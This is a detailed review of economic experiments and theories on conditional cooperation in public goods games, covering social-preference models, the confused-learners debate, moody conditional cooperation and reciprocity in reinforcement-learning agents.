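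Matthew Rabin formalized this idea in 1993, and Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended his theory in 2004 to games in which people move in turn. In their version, someone is kind to you if he gives you more than the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given you. In the Zurich game, another player's contribution is worth between 0 and 8 tokens to you, so he is kind if he gives more than 10 of his 20 tokens and unkind if he gives fewer. You want to raise the earnings of people who were kind to you and lower those of people who were unkind.

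This theory also fits the shape of the schedules poorly. If we leave aside what the others expected in return, a reciprocator's wish to give grows in proportion to how far the others' average contribution exceeds 10, while each token she gives costs her 0.6. Her schedule is therefore a single step, because she gives nothing until their average is high enough to outweigh that cost, and everything once it is. The theory also adds up kindness across the other players, which means she responds only to their average, but Cheung's conditional cooperators did not respond to the average alone.

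Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's 2006 theory comes closer to ordinary matching. They measure kindness by comparing the two people's earnings, and give it less weight if the other person did not intend it. A reciprocator in their theory wants roughly equal earnings, as an inequality-averse player does, but wants them more when the other person's generosity was deliberate. Other economists have suggested that people respond more to character than to intentions, and are generous towards those who seem generous.

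### Guilt and norms

Guilt aversion is the wish not to give people less than they expect. Suppose the player takes the others' contributions as a sign of what they expect from her. If she then gives one token less than that, each of the three others loses 0.4 tokens, or 1.2 altogether, and she saves 0.6. She will match their contributions if each token of their disappointment bothers her more than half as much as losing a token of her own. Unlike an altruist, she has no reason to give more than they expect, because nobody is disappointed to receive more.

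Other people's beliefs are hard to observe, which makes guilt hard to test. Several research teams have tried to change what people think others expect from them while keeping the payoffs the same, with inconclusive results, according to Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*

Conformity means doing what others do, whatever it does to anyone's earnings. People may conform because they think others know something they don't, or because they take the usual behaviour to be the proper behaviour. In the second case economists speak of a social norm. Ernst Fehr and Ivo Schurtenberger proposed a model in which people pay a psychological cost for falling short of one. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, applied it to the contribution table by treating the others' average *G* as the norm. A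 player who gives *g* then has the utility

U = π − ρ × (*G* − *g*)² if *g* is below *G*, and U = π otherwise

where ρ is how strongly the norm weighs on her. In the standard game, the first token she holds back gains her 0.6 and costs ρ, so she matches exactly if ρ is above 0.6. The next token costs 3ρ and the one after that 5ρ. A player with a ρ of 0.1 therefore holds back three tokens and no more.

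The squared cost explains why people give less than the others but more than nothing, which Fehr and Schmidt's original formula cannot explain. It does not explain why the gap grows as the others give more. The player with a ρ of 0.1 gives 3 tokens fewer than the others whether they give 8 or 18, while a typical weak conditional cooperator gives about half of what the others give in every row. Fallucchi and colleagues estimate that a ρ between 0.015 and 0.03 fits weak conditional cooperators best across the four games they studied. In the standard game, even the higher value implies giving nothing until the others give more than 10 tokens.

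### Taking the motives away one at a time

The theories differ on what people respond to, so an experimenter can remove each factor in turn and see how much of the slope remains. Katuščák and Miklánek did this with 191 students in Prague, in groups of four with 10 tokens each. They set the return at 0.75 to make conditional cooperation common. The students spent three minutes changing contributions in a simulator that showed everyone's earnings, instead of answering control questions. They clicked 91 times on average.

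Each student then filled in four contribution tables, with every possible order of the four equally common. In all of them, the payoffs were the same and the players were real people who would receive the money. In the ordinary table, the other three group members had chosen their own contributions. In another, the experimenters made them contribute the amounts that three people outside the group had chosen. There was then no reason to reciprocate, because the group members hadn't chosen to be generous, but a student could still imitate what real people had done. In a third table, a computer set the others' contributions at random, so there was nobody to imitate, but the contributions still affected how much everyone earned. In the last, the computer again set the contributions at random, but the rows of the table referred to three other random numbers that were unrelated to anyone's contribution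 or earnings.

| What the rows of the table refer to | Motives that could still produce a slope | Average slope | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions the group members chose | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, other factors | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Contributions that outsiders chose | Conformity, inequality aversion, other factors | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Contributions that a computer set at random | Inequality aversion, other factors | 0.440 | 52.9% |
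| Unrelated random numbers | Other factors only | 0.322 | 40.8% |

Removing intentions hardly changed the slope, and Katuščák and Miklánek attribute only 0.5% of the ordinary slope to reciprocity. They attribute 10.5% to conformity, for which the evidence is borderline (p = 0.082), and 23.8% to inequality aversion, for which it is strong (p = 0.001). The remaining 65% appeared even when students were responding to meaningless numbers. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute it mostly to confusion and to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull answers towards it.

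This counts against the view that people match mainly for social reasons, especially because the return was high. At a return of 0.75, a player needs a β of only 0.25 to match, so inequality aversion should have had an unusually large effect. Students who saw the meaningless table first still had a slope of 0.473, so they were not simply carrying over a habit from the meaningful tables.

The exact percentages deserve less confidence because they depend on the assumption that the motives' effects add up. A student might match either to repay kindness or to imitate others, with each reason enough on its own. She would keep matching when the experimenters removed kindness, and stop only when they also removed the human example. They would then attribute all of her matching to conformity and none to reciprocity, because reciprocity was the motive they removed first.

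The categories are also broader than their names. Conformists include people who treat their group well because outsiders were generous, and reciprocators include people who match so as not to disappoint their group. Reciprocity's share is tiny, though, so guilt can explain little of the matching either. When Katuščák and Miklánek looked only at students who were conditional cooperators in the ordinary table, reciprocity accounted for 8.3% of the slope and other factors for 58%. They warn that selecting students this way probably exaggerates the role of reciprocity.

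Earlier studies that tried to separate the motives disagree about the importance of reciprocity, as Katuščák and Miklánek recount. Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005) showed people contributions from their own group and from another group, and attributed two thirds of the combined effect to reciprocity and one third to conformity. But everyone in the group had seen the other group's contributions before deciding. If members of your own group gave a different amount, you would be more inclined to imitate them than the outsiders, because they may have had a good reason. Some of the apparent reciprocity may therefore have been conformity. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2011) found that anchoring and inequality aversion mattered about equally and reciprocity only a little, but their game was so complicated that unusually few people cooperated conditionally. Ashley, Ball and Eckel (2010) also favoured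 inequality aversion over reciprocity as an explanation after reanalysing repeated games, in which players may have had strategic reasons for their choices.

Inequality aversion thus has better support than reciprocity. That is somewhat surprising, because people often use "reciprocity" as another word for conditional cooperation.

### Matching only where it helps everyone

The best evidence that some people match on purpose comes from games in which matching is sometimes a mistake. In the standard game, matching is never a mistake for the group, because every token given makes the group richer. Someone who matches out of concern for others would therefore fill in the same schedule as someone who copies the number in each row without thinking.

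Fallucchi and colleagues separated the two by changing what a kept token was worth. They had 148 people at the University of East Anglia fill in schedules for four games, with no feedback between games. Each game had groups of four, and each person had 20 tokens. A token in the pool always paid 40 pence to each member. In the standard game, a kept token was worth £1. In the Dominant game, the first kept token was worth 1 penny, the next 7 pence, and so on in steps of 6 pence up to £1.15 for the twentieth. The first seven tokens were each worth less than 40 pence to keep, so even a selfish player should put them in the pool.

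If the others give 3 tokens on average in this game, someone who copies them gives 3 and keeps 4 tokens worth a total of £1.12. If she put those 4 in the pool as well, she and the others would each get £1.60 back, so copying leaves everyone poorer. If the others give 15, however, matching them costs her money and benefits the group, as in the standard game.

In the other two games, the most profitable contribution also depended on what the others gave:

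| Game | Most profitable if others give 0 | If others give 7 | If others give 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dominant | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Substitutes | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Complements | 4 | 7 | 11 |

In the standard game, 27% of the participants were strong conditional cooperators, who matched the others exactly or nearly so. Fallucchi and colleagues then examined the same people's behavior in the other three games, treating the schedule with the smallest average distance from the group's other schedules as typical. The typical strong conditional cooperator matched the others almost exactly when they gave more than 7 tokens, but gave the most profitable amount when they gave less. In Substitutes, this produced a V-shaped schedule that fell from about 9 tokens to 7 and then rose again, a shape that copying the number in each row would not produce.

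Eight participants made choices that left everyone worse off in Complements, 15 did so in Dominant and 16 in Substitutes. Only about a quarter of them were strong conditional cooperators, and only four participants made such choices in all three games. Fallucchi and colleagues report that strong conditional cooperators answered the comprehension questions about as quickly as people who maximised their own earnings, taking 115 seconds on average compared with 113. Participants who gave about half their tokens regardless of what others gave took 201 seconds, which suggests that they were more confused than the matchers.

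Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that complying with a norm best explains how strong conditional cooperators behave. Their model attaches no penalty to giving more than the norm, so a player gives 7 tokens when the others give 3 and matches them when they give 15. For warm glow to explain this pattern, it would have to be absent until the others gave exactly 7 tokens and then grow quickly, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

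Inequality aversion also fails to explain the pattern, though less obviously. In Dominant, matching at high contributions requires a β of up to about 0.65, which is plausible. But a player who gives 7 tokens when the others give 4 ends up 93 pence behind each of them, and she would give the seventh token only if her α were below about 0.08. Inequality aversion could therefore explain the pattern only if people minded being ahead a great deal and being behind hardly at all, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

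The norm model succeeds partly because it takes the others' average contribution as the standard and penalises only giving less than that, which matches how strong conditional cooperators behave. Guilt would produce the same behaviour if people believed that others expected them to give as much as those others had given. The experiment is therefore better at ruling out thoughtless copying than at identifying the motive.

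It is also mainly about the strong conditional cooperators. Another 22% of participants were weak ones, who gave about half as much as the others in the standard game. In Dominant and Complements, their schedules were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who maximised their own earnings. They may have a weaker version of the same motive, or they may lack it and have given in the standard game for some other reason.

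These results are hard to reconcile with the Prague experiment, where 60% of the ordinary conditional cooperators also conditioned on meaningless numbers. The difference may arise partly because the Prague figure includes people who matched only loosely. The presentation also differed, because Fallucchi and colleagues labelled every token on the screen with what it would earn and for whom. The labels seem to have made the incentives clearer, since only 6% of free riders gave anything in their ordinary contributions, compared with 22% in three earlier experiments.

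## The view that players are confused and learning what pays

If labelling each token with its earnings changes how people play, some of them probably misread the game without the labels. A rival account of conditional cooperation holds that most players misread it. They want to make money but don't know which contribution earns the most, so they treat what others give as a clue. As they see their earnings, they gradually learn that giving costs them money. Maxwell Burton-Chellew of the University of Lausanne calls this the confused learners hypothesis and has tested it in a series of experiments.

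### How a selfish player comes to match

Many joint efforts are worthwhile only if others join in. There is no point in lifting one end of a sofa if nobody lifts the other, so even someone who cares only about getting it upstairs will lift when the other person does. A player who thinks the common pool works the same way will fill in a rising contribution schedule to make money. The strategy method does not rule out this mistake, because a player who knows what the others have given can still misunderstand what her own tokens earn.

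Her earnings are a poor teacher. In the standard game, a player who gives *g* tokens while the other three give *x* on average earns

π = 20 − 0.6*g* + 1.2*x*

Suppose she gives 10 tokens and the others average 8. She earns 23.6. In the next round she gives 6, but the others happen to average only 5, and she earns 22.4. Giving less saved her 2.4 tokens, yet her earnings fell, because the others' contributions affect them more than her own do. Since the others' contributions vary, it takes many such rounds for her to learn that giving less earns her more. A group of such learners would start by giving middling amounts, since nobody knows what to do, and then gradually give less.

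This account fits the same three facts as the social one: rising schedules, generous starts and gradual declines. It also fits results from a game with no visible public good. Live Science describes an experiment in which players could put money into a "black box" that used an equation to determine how much to return. They contributed about as much as players of the standard game. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from data on 237 published games.

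### Contribution tables for computers

A player who matches others' contributions to be fair has no reason to do so when her partners are computers that gain nothing. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) used this to test the Zurich design in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. They had 72 people fill in a contribution table for a group whose other three members were computers that contributed at random. Each token a player contributed lost her 0.6 tokens. Even so, 50% (36 people) were conditional cooperators and 21% (15) were free riders, according to the passage of the paper that ZME Science quotes. These shares are close to those for human groups. Ferraro and Vossler found much the same in 2010 with 40 people.

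Burton-Chellew and colleagues also asked players whether the contribution that earns them the most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, because contributing zero always earns the most. Players who misunderstood tended to cooperate more, and the amount a person gave to computers correlated with the amount they gave to humans. The players had already worked through the standard control questions, which evidently did not guarantee that they understood the game.

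Katuščák and Miklánek recount several explanations that Burton-Chellew and colleagues offered for the confusion. The usual instructions describe giving as "investing", which may suggest a venture that pays off if others invest too. Only one of the four control questions illustrates the conflict between private and group earnings. The table may also lead players to vary their answers, as Levati and Zultan also argued.

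A sample of 72 is small, and the 2016 comparison relied on other researchers' results for human groups. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, therefore had 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table for both kinds of partner.

| | Human partners | Computer partners |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
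| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Others | 15% | 15% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Someone who matches others' contributions purely out of fairness would cooperate conditionally with humans and free ride with computers. Only 7% of participants did this, while 65% cooperated conditionally with both. Even when the table for computers was pre-filled with zeros, 58% of people changed the entries to make their contributions depend on the computers' contributions.

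Because everyone filled in two tables, some people may have carried their answers over from one to the other. Comparing only the first table each person filled in avoids this problem. In that table, 74% of the people who started with humans were conditional cooperators, compared with 73% of those who started with computers. The average contributions were 7.1 tokens to humans and 6.0 to computers. People therefore gave about 15% less to computers, but were about as likely to condition their contributions on what the computers gave.

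The 7% figure understates the effect of having human partners because it leaves out people who gave less to computers than to humans but still gave something. But across the whole sample, contributions to computers were 89% of those to humans, so these reductions cannot have been large on average.

### What giving to a computer can mean

Confusion is only one reason for giving to a computer. A player may give out of a lifelong habit of matching other people's efforts, even though she knows nobody gains. She may doubt the experimenter and suspect that a human collects the money. Or she may respond to the computer as if it were a person.

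Some evidence supports the last possibility. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* reports that people making the first move in a prisoner's dilemma treated a computer much as they treated a human, but defected 16% more against a roulette. However, they had no information about how the computer worked. In Lausanne, the instructions said that each computer would choose at random, and participants had to click a button to confirm that they were in a group with only the computer.

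Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin accept that habit might explain their results, but argue that this would still not justify the usual interpretation. If players wrongly follow habits with computers, they may do the same with strangers they will never meet again, and then neither game reveals what they want. This is a fair point about the shares of types, but it changes the argument, because a habit of matching others is a learned social rule, whereas better instructions should remove a mistake about the payoffs.

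The Prague experiment weakens the worry about who collects the money. Most of the slope remained when the numbers were meaningless, even though every group member was a real person who got paid. Katuščák and Miklánek had also replaced "invest" with "contribute" in the instructions to reduce confusion.

### Showing people what they earned

Experiments with computers cannot explain why contributions fall in human groups. Groups that give more also earn more, so players normally get two kinds of feedback together, and researchers have to separate them to explain the fall. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, did this with 616 people, again in Lausanne, who played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. The groups differed only in what their members saw after each round.

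| Shown after each round | Number of groups | Decline per round, in percentage points of the endowment | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| What the group gave | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Giving fell from 49% of tokens to 18% in groups that saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups that saw only contributions. The rates in the first and last rows are calculated from the differences that Burton-Chellew and Guérin report.

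The most informative comparison is between the groups that saw only contributions and those that saw both contributions and earnings. A player who understands the game can work out her earnings from what the group gave, so she learns nothing new by seeing them. Yet showing earnings as well made contributions fall by an additional 1.5 points per round (p = 0.007). The groups that saw only earnings provide a less clean comparison, because a player who understands the payoff formula can also use it to work out what the others gave.

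A comparison with computer partners suggests that seeing their earnings taught people something, rather than only reminding them of money. Everyone played one round with computers before the main game and another after it. Before, 82% gave the computers something, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. Afterwards the average was between 27% and 35%, and it fell most among people who had seen their earnings. Someone who understood the game from the beginning would have given the computers nothing in the first round, so their contribution could not have fallen.

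Burton-Chellew and Guérin also call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, but the evidence for this is weaker. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw others' contributions than in groups that saw nothing. This difference is not significant (p = 0.197), but its confidence interval extends to about 2.2 points, larger than the 1.7-point gap between seeing earnings and seeing contributions. Only 21 groups saw nothing, so the experiment cannot rule out a sizeable reaction to what others gave.

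At the end, the participants answered two unpaid questions. One was whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. Only 25% correctly said no, while 53% said yes and 19% said sometimes. Burton-Chellew and Guérin note that these shares are close to the usual shares of free riders and conditional cooperators, and suggest that the types may actually reflect how well players understand the game.

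Their own data show that this cannot be the full explanation. Of the 153 people who answered correctly, 75 (49%) still gave tokens to the computers after nine rounds, compared with 77% of everyone else. The question may be too easy to pass, since a player who believes that giving 10 tokens is always best will also say that the others' contributions don't matter, or many people may give to computers for some reason other than this mistake.

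The other question was about aims. Of the 568 people who answered it, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 6% to earn more than the others. Another 28% said they had wanted equal outcomes, and 12% had wanted the group to earn as much as possible, even at their own expense. Burton-Chellew and Guérin think that selfishness was, if anything, underreported, because people don't like to admit to it. But people answered after nine rounds of falling contributions, so a disappointed cooperator who had ended up protecting her own money could sincerely have chosen the selfish option. And 40% still named a social aim, which is a large minority if such aims hardly matter, as the theory holds.

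Estimates of how much of the decline comes from learning vary widely. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion* (2011) compares the standard game with one that withheld the information players needed to understand it, so they stayed confused and could learn only by experience. By this comparison, learning explains 41% of the change in contributions. The paper treats this figure as a lower bound. Its upper bound comes from Houser and Kurzban (2002), who attributed the entire decline to confusion wearing off. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) also limited players' information in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, and concluded that simple learning cannot produce the dynamics that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

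### Two questions with opposite answers

If confusion produces the conditional pattern, teaching people the game properly should remove it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, ran two experiments with extra training and required participants to pass a quiz about the incentives before starting. They then asked participants how much a player should contribute to benefit herself most if the other group members contributed 30 units. Only 2.5% misunderstood in the first experiment and 4% in the second.

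These trained players gave more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types differed significantly between human and computer partners. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences are crucial when people play with people. The players still gave to the computers, which Wang and colleagues think may be mainly due to social norms.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that Wang and colleagues had also asked the question from 2016 in the second experiment, and that 74% of the 72 players got it wrong. That is about 53 people, compared with about 3 who failed the new question. At least 50 people must therefore have known how much to give when the others gave 30 units, but denied that the answer was the same for every other amount.

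Wang and colleagues do not think the older question is directly relevant to whether people misunderstand the game. Strømland and colleagues reply that anyone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly. They suggest that some players believed the others could react to them within the same round, which might make giving profitable. The new question cannot reveal this belief because it fixes what the others give.

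Neither question measures understanding well enough to settle the matter. Someone who says "zero" when the others give 30 can do the sum in one case, shortly after practising similar sums, but she may not see the general rule or remember it when she faces the table. The older question asks for the rule, but its wording is easy to misread. A player who knows that keeping everything always pays best may say that it "depends" because her total earnings depend on the others, or because she is thinking of later rounds. Guessing would also get the yes-or-no version right half of the time, so 74% wrong answers suggest a shared reading of the question, mistaken or not, more than guessing. The share of confused players in that experiment was probably well above 4% and may have been well below 74%.

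The low figure may not carry over to other experiments either. Strømland and colleagues cite a study by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström with 2,042 participants, who also had to pass a quiz first. About 40% wrongly answered a question similar to the new one, and the mix of types differed substantially between confused and unconfused participants. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between types and wrong answers to the older question, but 72 people are too few to detect any but a strong link.

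Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), two of the researchers behind the larger study, note in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues gave everyone the extended training, which included ten control questions with feedback. Without a group that got ordinary instructions, nobody can tell whether the training reduced confusion. Fosgaard and Wengström also prefer a paid six-item test that covers both what is best for the group and what is best for the player, and which found mistakes of both kinds. A player who doesn't realise that her tokens help the others may give less than she would like to. Confusion can therefore hide social motives as well as be mistaken for them, and Bayer and colleagues likewise doubt that it always makes people look more cooperative than they are. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Reply to Strømland et al.*) hold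 that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

Another experiment already had the kind of comparison group that Fosgaard and Wengström asked for. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies earn the most for the individual and for the group, and didn't tell the others. They found no significant difference between the two groups in their schedules, in what they gave over repeated rounds or in what they expected from others. If most people match others' contributions because they don't know what pays, telling them should flatten many schedules, so this result counts against the confused learners hypothesis. However, some players may have read the statement without taking it in, and the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

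### Moody conditional cooperation

A conditional pattern can also arise by trial and error among players who neither misread the rules nor want to return anyone's cooperation. The best-known example comes from experiments in which people sit on a network and play a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours at once, choosing the same action towards all of them. What they do next depends on what they did last. People who have just cooperated are more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected mostly defect again, whatever their neighbours did. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation, and write it as two probabilities of cooperating in the next round:

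- after cooperating: *p* × *x* + *r*
- after defecting: *q*

Here *x* is the fraction of neighbours who cooperated, *p* is how strongly a player responds to them, and *r* is the chance that the player cooperates again when none of them did. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) count at least five experiments with this pattern, including one with visitors aged 17 to 87 at a fair in Barcelona.

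For example, if *p* = 0.4, *r* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, and everyone's neighbours resemble the population as a whole, a first-round cooperation rate of 60% falls to 40%, 31% and 27% in the next three rounds and settles at 25%. Cooperation shows a typical decline even though nobody has changed their rule.

Reciprocity explains only half of this pattern. Someone who wants to repay her neighbours' cooperation should want to do so even after she has defected, and perhaps even more then, because they cooperated while she took advantage of them.

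Trial and error explains both halves more easily. Such a learner repeats any choice that brought her a satisfactory payoff and otherwise becomes more likely to switch. Suppose she plays the earlier two-person game with a return of 0.7 and is satisfied with an average of 24 or more per neighbour.

| Neighbours who cooperated | She earns by cooperating | Her reaction | She earns by defecting | Her reaction |
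|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | Switch | 20 | Switch |
| A quarter | 17.5 | Switch | 23.5 | Switch |
| Half | 21 | Switch | 27 | Keep defecting |
| Three quarters | 24.5 | Keep cooperating | 30.5 | Keep defecting |
| All | 28 | Keep cooperating | 34 | Keep defecting |

The player responds only to what she earned, not to what her neighbours did. After cooperating, she continues if enough of them cooperated, as a conditional cooperator would. After defecting among cooperators, she has no reason to change, because their cooperation made defecting pay well. The table also predicts that she will switch to cooperating after defecting among defectors, but when real people have just defected, their chance of cooperating next depends little on how many neighbours cooperated.

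Cimini and Sánchez tested a wider range of explanations by simulation. Their artificial players followed the moody rule, each with its own *p*, *q* and *r*, and revised these values as they played. Under most rules that had players copy one another, the result depended on the shape of the network, and the surviving values differed between runs. When players calculated their best response to their neighbours, cooperation disappeared. Only reinforcement learning produced stable values compatible with the human ones. When the payoff that learners treated as satisfactory was set between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, about 30% of players cooperated on every kind of network, in fair agreement with the experiments. Adding 20% of players who always defected lowered cooperation to 25% but did not change the learners' values.

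However, the simulated players started with the moody rule, so learning only adjusted its strength. Cimini and Sánchez therefore show that reinforcement can maintain a conditional response, but not that it can create one. A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, extends the claim to ordinary conditional cooperation.

Cimini and Sánchez do not believe that the people in these experiments were confused either. They propose that the rule arises from reinforcement, and they find the moody pattern just as clearly after leaving out the first rounds, when players would have been learning most. They also think people respond to the cooperation they observe and pay little attention to payoffs, nearly the opposite of what Burton-Chellew and Guérin concluded. A simple reinforcement learner does not always reproduce the human decline in contributions.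 In a 2026 benchmark, one such learner's contributions barely fell. Still, a player's cooperation can rise with that of others even if she has no preference for reciprocity, so researchers cannot infer her motive from the slope alone.

### Where the two views part

Both views predict a rising schedule in the ordinary game with ordinary instructions. They differ on players who fully understand the game, and the predictions are clearest if we also allow for habit.

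| Why people match | Slope when other people gain | Slope when nobody else gains |
|---|---|---|
| Social motives | Remains | Disappears |
| Confusion about payoffs | Disappears | Disappears |
| Habit of matching | Remains | Remains |

A decisive experiment would need four groups, covering each combination of ordinary or thorough instructions with the presence or absence of other people who gain. None of the experiments described above had all four. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin varied whether other people gained, but not the instructions. Wang and colleagues did the same, but trained everyone. Granulo and colleagues varied what players knew, but only with human partners.

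The thorough instructions should state that giving nothing earns a player the most in every row and that giving everything earns the group the most. The researchers should then test players' understanding of both facts with paid questions worded several ways, including the 2016 wording. They should compare everyone assigned to each kind of instruction, including those who fail the questions. If they dropped those people, the remaining trained players might be more numerate or more selfish than the untrained ones, and the comparison would no longer be random.

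In the condition where nobody else gains, dice rather than a computer should set the other contributions, since people may treat a computer as a partner. Each person should fill in only one table, so that nobody can copy answers from one table to the other. The researchers should compare slopes rather than types.

Suppose trained players' schedules rose by 0.4 tokens for each token other people gave, but by only 0.05 for each token the dice added. Social motives would explain that difference, but confusion could not. If both slopes were close to zero while untrained players still matched, the confused learners hypothesis would be right about most conditional cooperators. If both slopes were 0.4, it would mean people match out of habit, knowing what it costs them and that it helps nobody.

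## Reciprocity in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can only infer why a person matches what others give, but in reinforcement learning they choose the reward an agent is trained to maximize. They can start with agents rewarded only for their own earnings, check whether conditional cooperation appears, and add to the agents' design if it does not. The main additions described here date from 2017 to 2021. Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma or small video games with the same conflict of interest, not the standard public goods game.

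### Why agents that learn separately end up defecting

In the simplest approach, each agent adjusts its policy to raise its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Take the earlier two-person game with a return of 0.7. Untrained agents act roughly at random, so neither agent's choice affects what the other does next. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 21 on average and defecting earns 27. Both agents gradually shift towards defection, and defecting still earns 6 more at every stage of that shift.

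A partner that reciprocates could reverse this. Its cooperation in the next round is worth 14 to the agent, the return on the partner's 20 tokens. If there is a 95% chance of another round, and the partner is more likely by *d* to cooperate after the agent has cooperated, then cooperating pays when

0.95 × 14 × *d* > 6

so *d* must be above 0.45. Untrained agents start with a *d* near zero, and small steps towards reciprocity earn them nothing from a partner that is learning to defect.

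In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) tested whether agents learn to reciprocate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could see what both players had done in the last round, so they could have learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The games lasted 20 rounds on average and began as if both players had just cooperated. Even so, cooperation appeared reliably only when the payoffs made it the better choice anyway. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that people often come to cooperate when payoffs are in the range tested.

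In evolutionary models, tit-for-tat can spread among defectors because a few tit-for-tat players do very well when they meet each other. A learner paired with a defector has no tit-for-tat players to meet, so it doesn't get this benefit.

### Switching between two trained policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore hand-coded reciprocity into their agents. In Coins, one of their test games, two players share a 5-by-5 grid where coins in each player's colour appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair does best if each player collects only its own colour.

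In a game like this, no single move counts as "cooperate" or "defect", so the agent first has to learn what the two consist of. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one pair of agents on their own points, and these agents learned to grab every coin. They trained another pair on the sum of both players' points, and these learned to leave the other colour alone. The final agent stores both policies and switches between them as follows:

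1. It starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of the partner's moves with the move that this policy would have made.
2. If the moves differ, it simulates many continuations of the game from each. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds these gains to a running balance.
4. When the balance passes a limit, it plays the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. It then clears the balance and cooperates again.

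Suppose the limit is 3 points, and the partner keeps taking coins of the agent's colour. Each coin adds about 1 point to the balance, so after the fourth, the agent starts taking the partner's coins. The partner loses 2 points for each one, and the agent continues until the partner has lost more than 4 points.

The average scores in Coins show how this works out:

| Player | Against a cooperative partner | Against a selfish partner | Against a switching partner |
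|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Selfish | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Switching | 69 | −14 | 63 |

When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against a switching agent, the learner came to cooperate. A partner facing the switching agent earns 65 by cooperating and 32 by grabbing everything. A selfish learner can therefore learn to cooperate if its partner already reciprocates.

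Another agent turned selfish permanently as soon as its partner made any move that the cooperative policy would not have made. Two such agents scored only 2 points each, no better than selfish ones, because they treated an unfamiliar route to a coin as cheating, although many routes are harmless. Measuring what the partner gained avoids this mistake.

The switching agent is certainly a conditional cooperator, but training produced only its two ways of playing. The condition itself comes from its designers.

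### Judging a partner by one's own earnings

The switching agent has to see its partner's moves and simulate where they lead. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, replaced all this with one number, the agent's own average reward. The agent follows its cooperative policy while that average is above a threshold and its selfish policy otherwise. The threshold lies between what it would earn by cooperating with a cooperative partner and with a selfish one:

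threshold = (1 − *s*) × average with a cooperator + *s* × average with a selfish partner

where *s*, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is.

Their main test was a fishing game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on each side and swim across, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means letting young fish swim across.

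Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gets a mature fish in two rounds out of three if its partner lets young fish go, and in one round out of six if its partner catches them. A cooperating agent then averages 2 points per round with a cooperator and 0.5 with a selfish partner. With *s* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 points per round, or 17 points after ten rounds. The agent keeps cooperating if it has caught six mature fish by then, for 18 points, but turns selfish if it has caught only five, for 15 points.

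A perfectly honest partner sends five fish or fewer in ten rounds about 21% of the time. The agent then mistakes this bad luck for defection and begins to catch young fish, which lowers the honest partner's income too. If the partner follows the same rule, it may then retaliate against the agent's unjustified defection.

Raising *s* to 0.4 lowers the threshold to 1.4, so five fish are enough. False alarms then fall to 8%, but the chance of missing a selfish partner rises from 0.2% to 1.5%. More rounds reduce both errors. After 100 rounds with *s* = 0.2, an honest partner has only about a 2% chance of looking like a cheat.

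To allow for luck, Peysakhovich and Lerer simulate many cooperative games and base the threshold on a low result instead of the average. They also prove that if the partner keeps cooperating, the agent returns to cooperation in the long run, because playing selfishly against a cooperator raises the agent's average payoff. In the fishing game these agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and selfish partners could not exploit them for long.

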